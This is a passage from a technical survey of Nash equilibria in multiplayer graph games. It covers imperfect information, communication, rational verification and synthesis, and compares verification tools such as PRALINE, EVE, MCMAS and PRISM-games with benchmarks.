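In the region game, each player proposes a region and an action to take in it. This game must also be concurrent, because everyone's proposals still determine who acts first. Bouyer, Brenguier and Markey's 2010 paper on timed games introduced game simulation to justify replacing real delays with regions. The region game simulates the timed game, so if the region game has no equilibrium, neither does the timed game. Bouyer and colleagues describe the abstraction as preserving equilibria, so it can be used to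 compute them.

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of clocks. Joint moves combine the options of all players, but the finite game is still at most exponentially large. With reachability goals, checking each of the 2ⁿ sets of losers takes time polynomial in the size of this game, so the whole analysis runs in exponential time. No algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case, because deciding whether player A can force a win in a two-player turn-based timed game is EXPTIME-complete. If the two players have opposite goals, an equilibrium in which A loses exists exactly when A cannot force a win.

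In a turn-based timed game, each location belongs to one player, who chooses both the delay and the action, so an unexpected move identifies the deviator. *On Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Turn-Based Reachability Timed Games* (2020) reduces such games to region games through an ordinary bisimulation that ignores exact delays. The paper applies this reduction to subgame-perfect equilibria, whose strategies must form an equilibrium after every history, including those that follow a deviation.

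### Players who see only a public signal

So far, players have known the current state. In a wireless network, however, a device may learn only the total load and not what each other device is doing. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* models this with a signal that depends on the joint move and the next state. All players receive the same signal, and each also remembers her own actions. The earlier model is the special case in which the signal is the next state.

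One example in the paper has three players, whose plan leads to a state v2 and a yellow signal. Three deviations are possible in the first step:

| Who deviates | New state | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | v2 | yellow |
| player 2 | v1 | yellow |
| player 1 | v4 | green |
| player 3 | v5 | green |

After a yellow signal, players 1 and 3 cannot tell v1 from v2, so each must play the same action in both. Player 1 could gain by changing her action in v1, but this does not break the equilibrium. The play reaches v1 only if player 2 has already deviated, and a Nash equilibrium only has to rule out profitable deviations by a single player.

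After a green signal, player 2 knows that someone has deviated but not who, and needs one action that works in both v4 and v5. Players 1 and 3 know more. If player 1 did not deviate, she knows that player 3 did, so she can help punish player 3.

A set of suspects is no longer enough to describe this situation. A configuration of the new two-player game, called the epistemic game, contains pairs of a possible state and a possible deviator. After the green signal these are (v4, player 1) and (v5, player 3). After the yellow signal they are (v2, nobody) and (v1, player 2). Each round then goes as follows:

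1. Eve proposes a joint move for every pair. A player who is not the deviator in either of two pairs must have the same action in both.
2. Adam chooses a signal that could result if at most one player deviates.
3. The new configuration contains every pair that is consistent with this signal.

The original game has an equilibrium with given payoffs exactly when Eve has a strategy that produces these payoffs if Adam obeys and prevents every possible deviator from getting more than her given payoff. One set of pairs is enough for all players because everyone sees the same signals. A player who has followed the plan can rule out only the pairs that name her as the deviator.

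The epistemic game can be exponentially larger than the original because it tracks sets of states. The following table compares the constrained existence problem under different assumptions. A payoff is public if the signals alone determine it, and private if a player also needs her own actions to work it out.

| What players observe | Goals | Constrained existence |
|---|---|---|
| the state | parity | complete for polynomial time with parallel NP queries |
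| a public signal | parity, public payoffs | solvable with exponential memory, EXPTIME-hard |
| a public signal | mean payoff, public payoffs | solvable with exponential memory, EXPTIME-hard |
| a public signal | mean payoff, private payoffs | undecidable with two players |
| individual signals | ω-regular, public payoffs | undecidable with three players |

The EXPTIME lower bound for parity goals already holds for two players with Büchi goals. In the proof, one player has to recite the steps of a computation while the other monitors a single memory cell. The first player does not know which cell the other is monitoring, so she has to get all of them right.

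The undecidability result for private mean payoffs uses games with a blind player, who must fix her whole infinite sequence of actions in advance. No algorithm can decide in general whether some sequence guarantees her a positive long-run average. Hidden payoffs seem less of a problem for ω-regular goals. The paper suggests that the epistemic game could record enough about the past to check these goals, but does not work out the construction.

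When each player receives her own signal, equilibrium problems can be undecidable even for simple goals. Suppose two players share a reachability goal and a third has the opposite goal. An equilibrium in which the first two win exists exactly when they have strategies that defeat the third. Whether they have such strategies is known to be undecidable, because each partner has to coordinate with someone who has seen different things. Adding a round of matching pennies extends the result to the question of whether any equilibrium exists.

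### Players who warn each other

Communication can make up for some of the missing information. *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (Bouyer and Thomasset, 2019) studies players who see every state but only the actions of certain neighbours. A directed graph specifies who can observe whom, and players can attach messages of any length to their actions, with each message reaching only those who observe the action. A graph with no edges gives the suspect-game setting, while all actions are visible if every player can observe every other.

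In their five-player example, players 2, 3 and 4 each get a payoff of 1 if they follow the plan. Any one of them can get 2 by repeatedly diverting the play. Players 0 and 1 always get 0, and together they can reduce a deviator's payoff to 0, but only if both know who she is. The result depends on who can observe whom:

- If player 4 observes player 3, player 0 observes player 4, and player 1 observes player 0, the plan is an equilibrium. Reports about players 3 and 4 reach both punishers, and if no report arrives, they conclude that player 2 deviated.
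- If player 0 observes players 3 and 4 directly and player 1 observes player 0, the plan is also an equilibrium.
- If player 0 observes only player 4, the punishers cannot distinguish player 2 from player 3, and the plan is not an equilibrium.

Bouyer and Thomasset prove that, in every such game, a simple protocol achieves every equilibrium payoff that more elaborate messages could. Players stay silent while the states follow the plan. When the play leaves the plan, the deviator's neighbours announce her name, and everyone who hears it passes it on. Payoffs depend only on the states visited, which everyone sees, so the deviator's identity is the only other useful information. No method spreads it faster than this protocol. The players can ignore anything the deviator sends.

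A message may still arrive too late to stop a deviation. Suppose an observer D sees A's actions in the router network and can send messages to C. If the game lasts only one round, C grants the channel before D's message arrives, so a device that requests alone still wins. In the repeated game, A may receive the channel once, but C then knows who deviated and can refuse A from then on. If no message arrives, C knows that B made the request and refuses B instead. Both devices can therefore lose in an equilibrium of the repeated game, even though C never sees an action directly.

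In repeated matrix games, where players face the same one-shot game in every round, earlier researchers let players encode a deviator's name in their actions. On a graph, the players may not finish encoding the name before the play enters a part of the graph it can never leave, so Bouyer and Thomasset use separate messages.

This version of the epistemic game records who might have deviated, who has received a warning, and whom the others still suspect. If the input contains the full transition table, Eve has polynomially many configurations. But she may have exponentially many proposals to choose from, because each proposal gives every player an action for each possible deviator. For a fixed number of players, the construction has polynomial size, and an algorithm can decide the constrained existence problem for parity goals in polynomial space.

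## From equilibria to a verdict on the system

Ordinary verification checks whether a property P holds on every run of the system, including runs on which components act against their own interests. Rational verification considers only the runs that equilibria produce.

### Three questions

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, distinguish three questions about a game and a property P:

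- Non-emptiness: does the game have an equilibrium?
- E-Nash: does P hold on the outcome of some equilibrium?
- A-Nash: does P hold on the outcome of every equilibrium?

The existence algorithms answer the first question directly. For E-Nash, the algorithm accepts a lasso only if P also holds on it. The suspect game stays the same because P doesn't have to hold after a deviation. For A-Nash, the algorithm searches for an equilibrium that violates P. If it finds one, the answer is no, and the engineer can inspect that equilibrium as a counterexample. Otherwise the answer is yes.

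If P depends on the order of events, the search runs on the product of the game and an automaton for P. This automaton can be nondeterministic, unlike those for the players' goals, because the search can choose the automaton's run along with the lasso.

The answer to A-Nash is trivially "yes" if the game has no equilibrium. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so it is true both that every equilibrium ends in "match" and that every equilibrium ends in "differ". The engineer should therefore first check whether an equilibrium exists. Asking A-Nash about both P and its negation also works, since both answers can be "yes" only if there is no equilibrium.

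The next table gives the answers to the three questions for the one-shot router example, where P is "the network reaches ok". The last column gives them for the game with the opening round of matching pennies between C and a new player added, where exit counts as a win for C.

| Question | Hidden requests | Visible requests | Hidden requests and an opening round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an equilibrium exist? | yes | yes | no |
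| Does some equilibrium reach ok? | no | yes | no |
| Do all equilibria reach ok? | no | no | yes, but only because there are none |

When requests are hidden, one device receives the channel in every equilibrium, but when they are visible, the result depends on which equilibrium the components settle on. Ordinary model checking would not distinguish these two networks, because both have runs that reach ok and runs that do not.

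### Temporal logic and reactive modules

Engineers often write properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how facts change along a run. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has the operators X φ (φ holds at the next step) and φ U ψ (ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that). The common abbreviation F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step, and G φ means that φ holds now and at every later step. For example, F ok means that the network reaches ok, GF charger expresses the Büchi objective of returning to the charger infinitely often, and G (call → F delivery) means that a delivery eventually follows every call. LTL can also express rules about order. The formula G (leave → (¬enter U disinfected)) requires a robot that leaves an isolation ward to eventually disinfect itself and not to enter another ward before then.

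Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge used LTL to express both the property and the players' goals, in systems built from reactive modules. A reactive module controls some true-or-false variables through a list of guarded commands. Each command has a condition on the current state and an action that gives the module's variables new values. If several commands have true conditions, the module chooses one of them; if none does, its variables keep their values. All modules update at the same time, so the system is a concurrent game with the modules as players.

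Gutierrez and colleagues use reactive modules to describe servers that keep copies of the same data. Server i controls one variable sᵢ, which is true while the server handles requests from clients and false while it is ready to exchange updates, or "gossip", with other servers. It has three commands:

- if sᵢ is true, keep it true;
- if sᵢ is true, make it false;
- if sᵢ is false and some other server is also gossiping, make sᵢ true.

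Each server has the goal GF ¬sᵢ, to be in gossip mode infinitely often. The researchers checked that in every equilibrium at least one server keeps returning to its clients. With two or more servers, this property holds on every run, since the third command sends them all back to their clients whenever they are all gossiping. The equilibrium assumption matters for the property that every server gossips infinitely often. This fails on the run where all servers handle clients forever, but it holds in every equilibrium because a server can secure its own goal by switching to gossip mode whenever it is handling clients. Comparing the A-Nash answer with an ordinary model check therefore shows whether a guarantee depends on the components' rationality.

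### From LTL goals to parity games

To answer the three questions for LTL goals, Gutierrez and colleagues reduce them to a collection of two-player parity games:

1. Translate each player's goal into a deterministic parity automaton, and form the product of these automata with the game. Every player then has a parity goal.
2. Choose a set W of winners. All other players are losers.
3. For each loser, compute her punishing region, which contains the states from which the others can together make her fail.
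4. Delete every state that lies outside some loser's punishing region. Also delete every joint move from which a loser could leave her punishing region by changing only her own action.
5. Look for a path in the remaining graph on which every player in W wins. For E-Nash, P must hold on this path too.

If step 5 fails for one set W, the algorithm tries the next. If step 5 succeeds, the algorithm also yields the players' strategies as finite-state machines. These machines follow the path until a player deviates, record which player it was, and then punish that player.

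Step 3 uses the parity games. In these games, as in the suspect game, the coalition chooses its actions first and the loser replies. Each game has only one possible deviator, since players in this framework see all actions.

The method can give a wrong answer if players see only states. In the router example with hidden requests, x lies in the punishing regions of both A and B, so the five steps would accept the path to ok, although no equilibrium ends there. For such systems the engineer needs the suspect game.

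The first step requires the most computation, because a deterministic parity automaton for a formula of length k can have about 2^(2^k) states, which is already more than four billion for k = 5. Many formulas need far fewer states; GF p, for example, needs only two. The rest of the algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of states of the original game and exponential in the number of players.

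With LTL goals, all three questions are complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. No algorithm can avoid this worst case, because the questions include LTL synthesis, the problem of building a system that meets an LTL formula against a hostile environment. In a turn-based game where the environment's goal is the negation of the system's, the system wins in every equilibrium exactly when it has a strategy that always wins, and deciding whether it has one is 2EXPTIME-hard. The questions remain in 2EXPTIME when the game is described compactly with reactive modules. The full graph may be exponentially larger than the modules, but the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of that graph.

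With LTL goals, E-Nash also reduces to checking whether a game that is only linearly larger has an equilibrium. One reduction adds two players who each choose heads or tails and have no other influence on the system. The first wins if P holds or the choices match, and the second wins if P holds or the choices differ. Both win if P holds. If P fails, one of them loses and could win by switching her choice. The new game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one that satisfies P. Unlike the opening round of matching pennies, this construction can also enforce upper bounds such as "A loses", because the negation of an LTL goal is also an LTL formula.

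### Goals that cost less

Simpler goals avoid the doubly exponential translation. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, prove the following results for E-Nash:

| Players' goals | Property P | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
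| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

GR(1) is the part of LTL that consists of formulas such as

(GF lift ∧ GF charger) → (GF medicine ∧ GF meals).

Here the robot must keep delivering both medicine and meals, as long as a lift and the charger keep becoming available. An automaton needs only two counters to check such a goal, one that tracks the assumptions in turn and one that tracks the required events in turn. With m assumptions and n required events, the counters multiply the number of states by (m + 1)(n + 1), which is nine in this example. GR(1) in this form cannot express one-off events or rules about order, so the engineer has to record those in the states.

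If the players have GR(1) goals but P is an LTL formula, the problem is in the same class as ordinary LTL model checking. It cannot be easier, because LTL model checking is the special case in which every player's goal is trivially true, so every run is an equilibrium outcome.

For mean-payoff goals, the algorithm first computes the highest long-run average that each player can secure from each state when all the others oppose her. It then guesses a threshold for each player from this finite list of values and deletes the joint moves from which she could deviate to a state worth more to her than her threshold. Finally, it looks for a lasso on which P holds and every player receives at least her threshold. If P is a GR(1) formula, linear programming can do this last step, using one variable per transition for how often the cycle uses it. A-Nash is then in coNP, because an equilibrium that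 violates P is a short proof that the answer is no.

The same method can measure how well or badly the players do as a group. Gutierrez and colleagues show that deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies P and has a total payoff above or below a given number is no harder than E-Nash. The same is true for the worst-off player's payoff. An engineer can approximate the best and worst totals by repeatedly halving the interval of possible values. If the total must lie between 0 and 100, ten tests determine each one to within 0.1.

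Another way to reduce the computational complexity is to allow only memoryless strategies, which depend on the current state alone. Najib studies a logic that asks whether a group of players has one joint strategy that enforces a temporal property and also guarantees given long-run averages. With a single average, model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete if strategies may use finite memory, but it is in PSPACE if they must be memoryless. The restriction can exclude sensible behaviour. In the two-robot warehouse example, no memoryless plan can keep serving both production lines, but a controller with two memory states can. The restriction has a further drawback for equilibria, since a memoryless player cannot remember that someone has deviated unless the state records it.

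### Writing the equilibrium condition as a formula

Instead of using a special algorithm, an engineer can express E-Nash in a logic with quantifiers over strategies:

there are strategies σ₁, …, σₙ such that P holds on their outcome and, for every player i and every strategy τ, if i's goal holds on the outcome of σ[i ↦ τ], then it also holds on the outcome of σ.

Strategy Logic and ATL with strategy contexts can both express this condition. The formula quantifies existentially over profiles and then universally over deviations, so its quantifiers alternate once. Bouyer and colleagues note that model checking such formulas is 2EXPTIME-complete.

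With LTL goals, the complexity class is therefore the same as for the reduction to parity games, but with Büchi objectives, a general model checker lacks the polynomial-time guarantee of the direct algorithm. The advantage of the logical approach is that the engineer can ask about another kind of stability or fix one component's strategy by changing the formula, without designing a new algorithm. However, standard Strategy Logic has no terms for payoffs, as Najib points out, so she cannot use it to compare a player's mean payoff before and after a deviation.

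### Checking one component against rational others

A-Nash treats all components alike, but an engineer often controls only one of them. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) describes systems that combine ordinary reactive code with autonomous robots and human users. The engineer can write the code, but can only make assumptions about the goals of the robots and users.

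Brice illustrates the task with a self-driving car whose first priority is that nobody dies. If the verifier assumes that all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, the best strategy is to leave the car locked in a garage. A more useful requirement is that the car behaves well whenever the other drivers respond rationally to it.

Brice calls the component under test Leader and takes its strategy as given, as a finite-state machine. A profile that contains this strategy is a Leader-fixed Nash equilibrium if no player other than Leader can gain by deviating. The strategy passes the test if Leader's payoff exceeds a given threshold in every such equilibrium.

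The test reduces to A-Nash. The verifier builds the machine into the game, so that each state also records the machine's memory and Leader no longer has choices. If the machine is nondeterministic, an extra player called Demon, who is indifferent to the result, makes the machine's choices. The Leader-fixed equilibria of the original game correspond to the ordinary equilibria of this product game.

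In the repeated router network, suppose the engineer controls C and wants both devices to keep receiving the channel. She programs C to alternate its grants between A and B, which takes two memory states and does not require C to see who asked. A hostile environment can defeat this program by keeping both devices quiet forever, but that is not an equilibrium. If the network entered x only finitely often, A could choose the opposite of B's planned action in every round. The network would then enter x every time, and A would keep receiving the channel. So in every equilibrium between the devices, the network enters x infinitely often and both devices win. Such an equilibrium exists, for example when A always asks and B never does, so the result is not vacuous. When C was free to choose its strategy, the network also had equilibria that shut out one device.

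Brice gives these complexities for turn-based games:

| Players' payoffs | Does Leader's strategy pass against every rational response? |
|---|---|
| Parity | coNP-complete |
| Mean payoff | coNP-complete |
| Discounted sum | a program can confirm every "yes"; at least as hard as the complement of the target discounted-sum problem |
| Energy | undecidable, but a program can confirm every "no" |

The complexity results for testing Leader's strategy are the same as those for constrained existence, but with "yes" and "no" exchanged, because a strategy fails exactly when the product has an equilibrium in which Leader's payoff is too low. The same argument works for simultaneous moves. With parity goals and hidden actions, the test takes polynomial time with parallel NP queries, since that class is closed under exchanging "yes" and "no".

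In turn-based games with these payoffs, a Nash response to a finite-state strategy always exists. With simultaneous moves, one may not exist. For example, if the referee in the refereed version of matching pennies is programmed to count the round, Even and Odd are left with ordinary matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. The referee then vacuously passes every test, including "the referee cancels the round". The engineer therefore has to check that the product has an equilibrium before trusting the result.

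### Building a component for rational surroundings

If no strategy is given, the engineer can use an algorithm to construct one. Researchers call this rational synthesis and study two versions, which differ in whether the engineer can also tell the other components what to do.

In the cooperative version, the algorithm returns a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for every other component. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, require that the system meets its goal if everyone follows the suggestions, and that no other component gains by deviating from them. Since the system meets its goal, it has nothing to gain by deviating either, so for Nash equilibria, cooperative synthesis is the same as finding an equilibrium in which the system wins.

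Their example is a file-sharing network with two agents. Each wants to download infinitely often but can download only while the other is uploading, and neither cares about uploading. Agent 0 cannot guarantee its goal, because agent 1 might never upload. But agent 0 can upload in the first step and from then on copy what agent 1 did in the previous step. Agent 1 can then keep downloading only if it also keeps uploading. If both agents follow this rule and always try to download, both reach their goals.

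Cooperative synthesis is justified if the designer can coordinate the components. Fisman and colleagues compare the suggested strategies to a technical standard from a recognised body such as the IEEE. A programmer who implements a standard usually expects other programs to implement it too. If the standard is an equilibrium, she has no reason to depart from it. *Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) likewise describes the cooperative version as suitable when the system can propose a profile to the other players.

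Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi introduced the non-cooperative version for designers who cannot do this. They require the system's strategy to achieve its goal in every equilibrium among the other components, because rational components may choose one that the designer did not suggest. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) points out that a cooperative solution guarantees the specification only as long as the components agree to follow the chosen equilibrium.

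The one-shot router example with visible requests separates the two versions. Suppose the designer controls C and wants the network to reach ok. C has four possible strategies:

| C grants a lone request to | Final states of the equilibria between A and B |
|---|---|
| always A | pA |
| always B | pB |
| the device that asked | ok, pA, pB |
| the device that stayed quiet | ok, pA, pB |

Cooperative synthesis succeeds because C can, for example, plan to favour the quiet device and suggest that both devices stay quiet. Non-cooperative synthesis fails because every strategy for C leaves an equilibrium in which the network ends in pA or pB. The cooperative result is useful to a designer who can publish a protocol for all three components, but not to one who only sells routers.

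For some goals, one strategy solves both versions. In the file-sharing network, agent 1 can always reach its goal against agent 0's copying rule, so every rational response reaches it. Agent 1 then uploads infinitely often, and agent 0, which is always trying to download, also reaches its goal. Similarly, alternating the grants in the repeated router network is a non-cooperative solution because a component can reach its own goal only in a way that also serves the designer's.

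Vacuous verdicts are more dangerous in synthesis than in verification, because the algorithm can choose a strategy that leaves the others without an equilibrium. In the referee game, "count the round" formally solves the non-cooperative problem for every specification. Brice shows that this can happen even in turn-based games if Leader may use infinite memory. In one discounted-sum game, Leader can make another player want to leave a state eventually, but as late as possible, so no rational response exists. A designer should therefore also require that at least one rational response exists.

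Building a strategy is usually harder than checking one. For turn-based parity games, Brice reports that non-cooperative synthesis is PSPACE-hard and in EXPTIME, while checking a given strategy is coNP-complete. For LTL goals, Gutierrez and colleagues report that cooperative and non-cooperative synthesis are both 2EXPTIME-complete. The first proofs that both are decidable used translations into Strategy Logic. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) gives formulas for both versions when components see only part of the state.

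Recent work has widened the gap between checking and building, since only checking is decidable with ω-automatic preferences. For mean-payoff games with several rational components, Brice's 2025 thesis leaves open whether non-cooperative synthesis is decidable, even if Leader may use only finite memory. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) extends the synthesis problem to environments whose responses must remain an equilibrium after every history.

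## Tools and what they have measured

Several programs implement parts of this theory, but they answer different questions.

| Tool | Input | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| PRALINE | variables, update rules and a numerical payoff for each state | computes pure equilibria |
| EVE | reactive modules and LTL goals | decides existence, E-Nash and A-Nash for pure equilibria |
| MCMAS-SLK | a system model and a Strategy Logic formula | decides whether the formula holds for memoryless strategies; the formula can describe an equilibrium |
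| PRISM-games 3 | modules with probabilities, and goals about probabilities or rewards | computes or approximates randomised equilibria |
| ATL\*AS, VITAMIN | a system model and a formula about what a group can enforce | checks strategic ability, not equilibria |
| Learning methods | a simulator and goals on finite runs | approximate randomised equilibria |

### PRALINE

*PRALINE* (Brenguier, 2013) describes a program that computes pure equilibria with the suspect game. According to Bouyer and colleagues, the program implements their algorithm for Büchi goals with the maximise preorder. The user describes a game with whole-number variables, such as the power level of each phone, and states which actions are legal and how they change the variables. PRALINE builds the state graph from this description. A formula gives each player a whole number in every state, and her payoff for a play is the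 highest number she receives infinitely often.

PRALINE originated at LSV, a French computer science laboratory, whose page for the tool gives two small examples. The medium-access game described earlier has 5 states and 10 transitions, and PRALINE finds an equilibrium in which each device sends one message. The power-control game has 9 states and 25 transitions, and PRALINE finds one equilibrium in which each phone's payoff is 110 and another in which it is 94.

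The user can also play against a computed equilibrium. In the equilibrium with payoff 110, both phones stay at power level 1. If the user raises phone 1 to level 2, its payoff in that state is 131, and PRALINE lists phone 1 as the only suspect. The strategy then raises phone 2 to level 2 as well, which leaves phone 1 with 94 from then on. Phone 1 receives 131 only once, so it does not gain by deviating. LSV gives no running times for these examples.

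### EVE and MCMAS-SLK

EVE implements the reduction from LTL goals to parity games described in the previous section. If it finds an equilibrium, it also reports which players achieve their goals.

MCMAS-SLK extends MCMAS, a general model checker for multi-agent systems, to Strategy Logic. It has no special procedure for equilibria, so the engineer writes the equilibrium condition as a formula, and the program labels each state with the parts of the formula that hold there. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that it considers only memoryless strategies, so it can miss equilibria in which players have to remember a deviation.

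A related tool, MCMAS-SL[1G], covers a smaller fragment of Strategy Logic in which each block of quantifiers applies to a single goal. This fragment cannot express Nash equilibria, because the equilibrium condition compares a player's result before a deviation with her result after it.

### How the three tools compare

Gutierrez and colleagues ran EVE, PRALINE and MCMAS on the gossip protocol from the previous section and on a replica-control protocol, in which processes vote on who may access shared data. They tested each protocol with two to eight players, on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory and with a two-hour limit per run. The table gives the largest number of players for which each tool finished, with the time in seconds.

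| Protocol and question | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip, existence | 8 players, 4,697 s | 7 players, 5,156 s | 4 players, 761 s |
| Gossip, E-Nash | 6 players, 634 s | 4 players, 548 s | 4 players, 3,258 s |
| Gossip, A-Nash | 6 players, 336 s | 4 players, 549 s | 4 players, 3,273 s |
| Replica control, existence | 8 players, 167 s | 7 players, 2,160 s | 5 players, 1,729 s |
| Replica control, E-Nash | 8 players, 486 s | 5 players, 1,547 s | 5 players, 6,591 s |
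| Replica control, A-Nash | 8 players, 747 s | 5 players, 1,555 s | 4 players, 11 s |

MCMAS was the fastest of the three with two or three players, but its running times rose steeply with more players. For the gossip protocol, the existence check took 0.02 seconds with three servers and almost 13 minutes with four.

EVE's lead is largest for E-Nash and A-Nash, but the test favours it there because PRALINE and MCMAS do not support these questions directly. The researchers gave them the game extended with two players who each choose heads or tails, which multiplies the number of joint moves by four. On the existence question, which needs no extra players, PRALINE handled only one player fewer than EVE.

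The tools can also give different answers, because players see actions in EVE but only states in PRALINE and MCMAS. One experiment used larger versions of the three-player game whose equilibrium disappears when a model checker merges two equivalent states. As the theory predicts, EVE found an equilibrium in the merged version, while PRALINE and MCMAS found none in any run that finished. On a game with 50 states and 800 transitions, EVE took 656 seconds and PRALINE took 790.

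In the version with separate states, MCMAS found equilibria with 6 and 9 states but answered "no" with 12, where the other two tools found one. Gutierrez and colleagues attribute this to the restriction to memoryless strategies. A "no" from MCMAS therefore does not prove that the components have no equilibrium.

### A replica-control protocol from model to verdict

The replica-control protocol is a modified version of Gifford's voting protocol, which keeps copies of a data item consistent by letting only one process access it at a time. With eight processes, the model has nine states:

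- In each state qᵢ, from q₁ to q₈, process i requests access and the other seven vote "yes" or "no".
- If a majority of the eight processes vote "yes", the system moves to q₀, where process i gets access. Otherwise, it moves to the next request.
- From q₈ the system always moves to q₀, and from q₀ it returns to q₁.

Each process i is a player whose goal is to get access infinitely often, which means that the play must visit q₀ directly after qᵢ infinitely often. Gutierrez and colleagues used EVE to check two desired properties of the protocol, and report that both hold. The E-Nash check took 486 seconds and showed that the system has no equilibrium in which the data is never updated. The A-Nash check took 747 seconds and showed that every process keeps getting access in every equilibrium.

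The rules above are simple enough to check by hand. No play can leave the data without updates, because q₈ always leads to q₀. The first guarantee therefore holds on every run, and an ordinary model checker could have confirmed it without assuming rationality.

The second guarantee does not follow from the published rules. Suppose all processes always vote "no". The system then passes through q₁ to q₈ in order, and only process 8 gets access. None of the other seven can change this alone, because one "yes" is not a majority. The profile is therefore an equilibrium in which those seven never get access. Either the tested model contains a rule missing from the published description, or the answer to the A-Nash question should be "no".

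### PRISM-games and probabilities

PRISM-games extends PRISM, a model checker for systems with chance. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *PRISM-games 3.0*, added simultaneous moves and equilibria. Their equilibria differ from those in PRALINE and EVE in several ways:

- Players may randomise, and so may the transitions.
- The equilibria must be subgame-perfect.
- Among the equilibria, the tool looks for one with the highest (or lowest) total value for the players.
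- If a goal has no time limit, an exact equilibrium may not exist, so the tool computes an ε-equilibrium.

An engineer can use PRISM-games to find how well the players could do together in equilibrium. It does not solve A-Nash, the problem of checking whether a property holds in every equilibrium, because a property of the best equilibrium may not hold in the others. It also avoids the general problem of whether a game with chance has an equilibrium, which is undecidable.

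The tool treats the players' choices in each state as a one-shot game. It starts with estimates of what each player can expect from later states, finds the equilibria of these games, and uses the results to update the estimates. For a fixed number of steps, it can work backwards from the end. Otherwise, it repeats the updates until the values barely change. Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that both this stopping rule and rounding errors can make the results inaccurate.

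In one case study, two robots cross a 10-by-10 grid in opposite directions. Obstacles may delay them at random, and both fail if they collide. Each robot wants to reach its destination within a fixed number of moves. The model has 159,202 states and 10,765,010 transitions. Computing the highest probability of success that one robot can guarantee against the other took 114.5 seconds, while computing an equilibrium took 1,080 seconds, not counting the time to build the model. The equilibrium gave the robots a better average chance of success than a plan in which one robot pursued its goal alone.

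The PRISM-games model collection also allows a direct comparison with PRALINE. It includes PRALINE's medium-access game, and PRISM's version of the power-control game adds a probability that an attempt to raise the power level fails.

### Tools that check strategic ability

*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a model checker for ATL\*, a logic that states which temporal properties a group of players can enforce against everyone else. The tool does not decide whether an equilibrium exists, but it can handle one part of an equilibrium check by determining whether the other players together can make a deviator fail, provided they know who she is.

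ATL\*AS represents sets of states by compact diagrams instead of listing every state. In a comparison with MCMAS-SL[1G], both tools analysed a scheduler for processes that share a resource, checking whether each process can ensure that it never waits forever. With two processes and 9 states, MCMAS-SL[1G] took 0.15 seconds and ATL\*AS took 0.94. With six processes and 257 states, MCMAS-SL[1G] took almost 17 hours and ATL\*AS took 21 seconds.

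Systems that stop after a fixed number of steps are easier still to check. In a cybersecurity model, an attacker tries to take over five servers while two defenders share a limited budget. ATL\*AS checked versions with more than a million states in under an hour. The researchers also used it to find the smallest budget with which the defenders could guarantee that the attacker did not control a server after ten steps. That budget was between 10 and 14 units, depending on how the defenders judged suspicious activity.

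VITAMIN is a framework for combining different logics, models and algorithms in one tool. Ferrando and Malvone (2024) describe a prototype that runs in a web browser and guides inexperienced users through questions about the agents, states and actions. In their example with two agents and four states, VITAMIN verifies that the agents can reach a chosen state by cooperating. They publish no benchmarks, arguing that VITAMIN can incorporate the algorithms it would be compared with.

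Other researchers have since added to VITAMIN. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions*, wrote a module for strategies that consist of a few if-then rules and have a limited energy budget. They applied it to a drone that must reach a rescue zone and avoid a hostile drone. Like VITAMIN's existing modules, theirs checks what a group can enforce. Short rules make strategies readable, but the program still has to search through many candidates. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) identifies this search as the main practical bottleneck.

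### Learning strategies instead of computing them

All the tools so far need a model of the system. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) instead lets agents learn by trial and error in a simulator whose transition probabilities they do not know. Each agent has a temporal goal for a run of limited length and should achieve it with at least a given probability. A finite automaton tracks the goal and rewards the agent at the end of a successful run.

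The researchers aim for an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.05, in which no agent can raise its probability of success by more than five percentage points. To test a learned profile, they train each agent further in turn while keeping the others fixed, then add up the gains. A large total shows that the profile is unstable, but a small total does not prove that it is stable, because more training might have found a better deviation.

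The experiments covered eight games with two or more players. In a game where two players had to hunt a stag together, the selected agent succeeded in every test run, and further training produced no improvement. In a harvesting game, the selected agent succeeded in about 82% of runs, above its required 80%, but the total gain from deviations was 0.206, which gives little reason to regard the profile as an equilibrium.

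One of the algorithms, Nash-Q, provably converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions, but it finished only the stag hunt and timed out after 96 hours on the other games. The faster algorithms have no general convergence guarantee.

Learning also cannot show that a requirement is impossible to meet. In a two-player pursuit game, the guard was supposed to catch the intruder with probability at least 0.3. A separate calculation showed that this probability is at most about 0.18 in any ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.05, so more training would not have helped.

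### Which tools are still in use

PRISM-games has the clearest record of continuing development. The download page of its parent tool, PRISM, lists version 3.2.1, from January 2024, as the current release of PRISM-games. PRISM itself reached version 4.11 in October 2026, according to its release page. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extended PRISM-games to support games whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, built on PRISM-games to study teams whose members must randomise independently.

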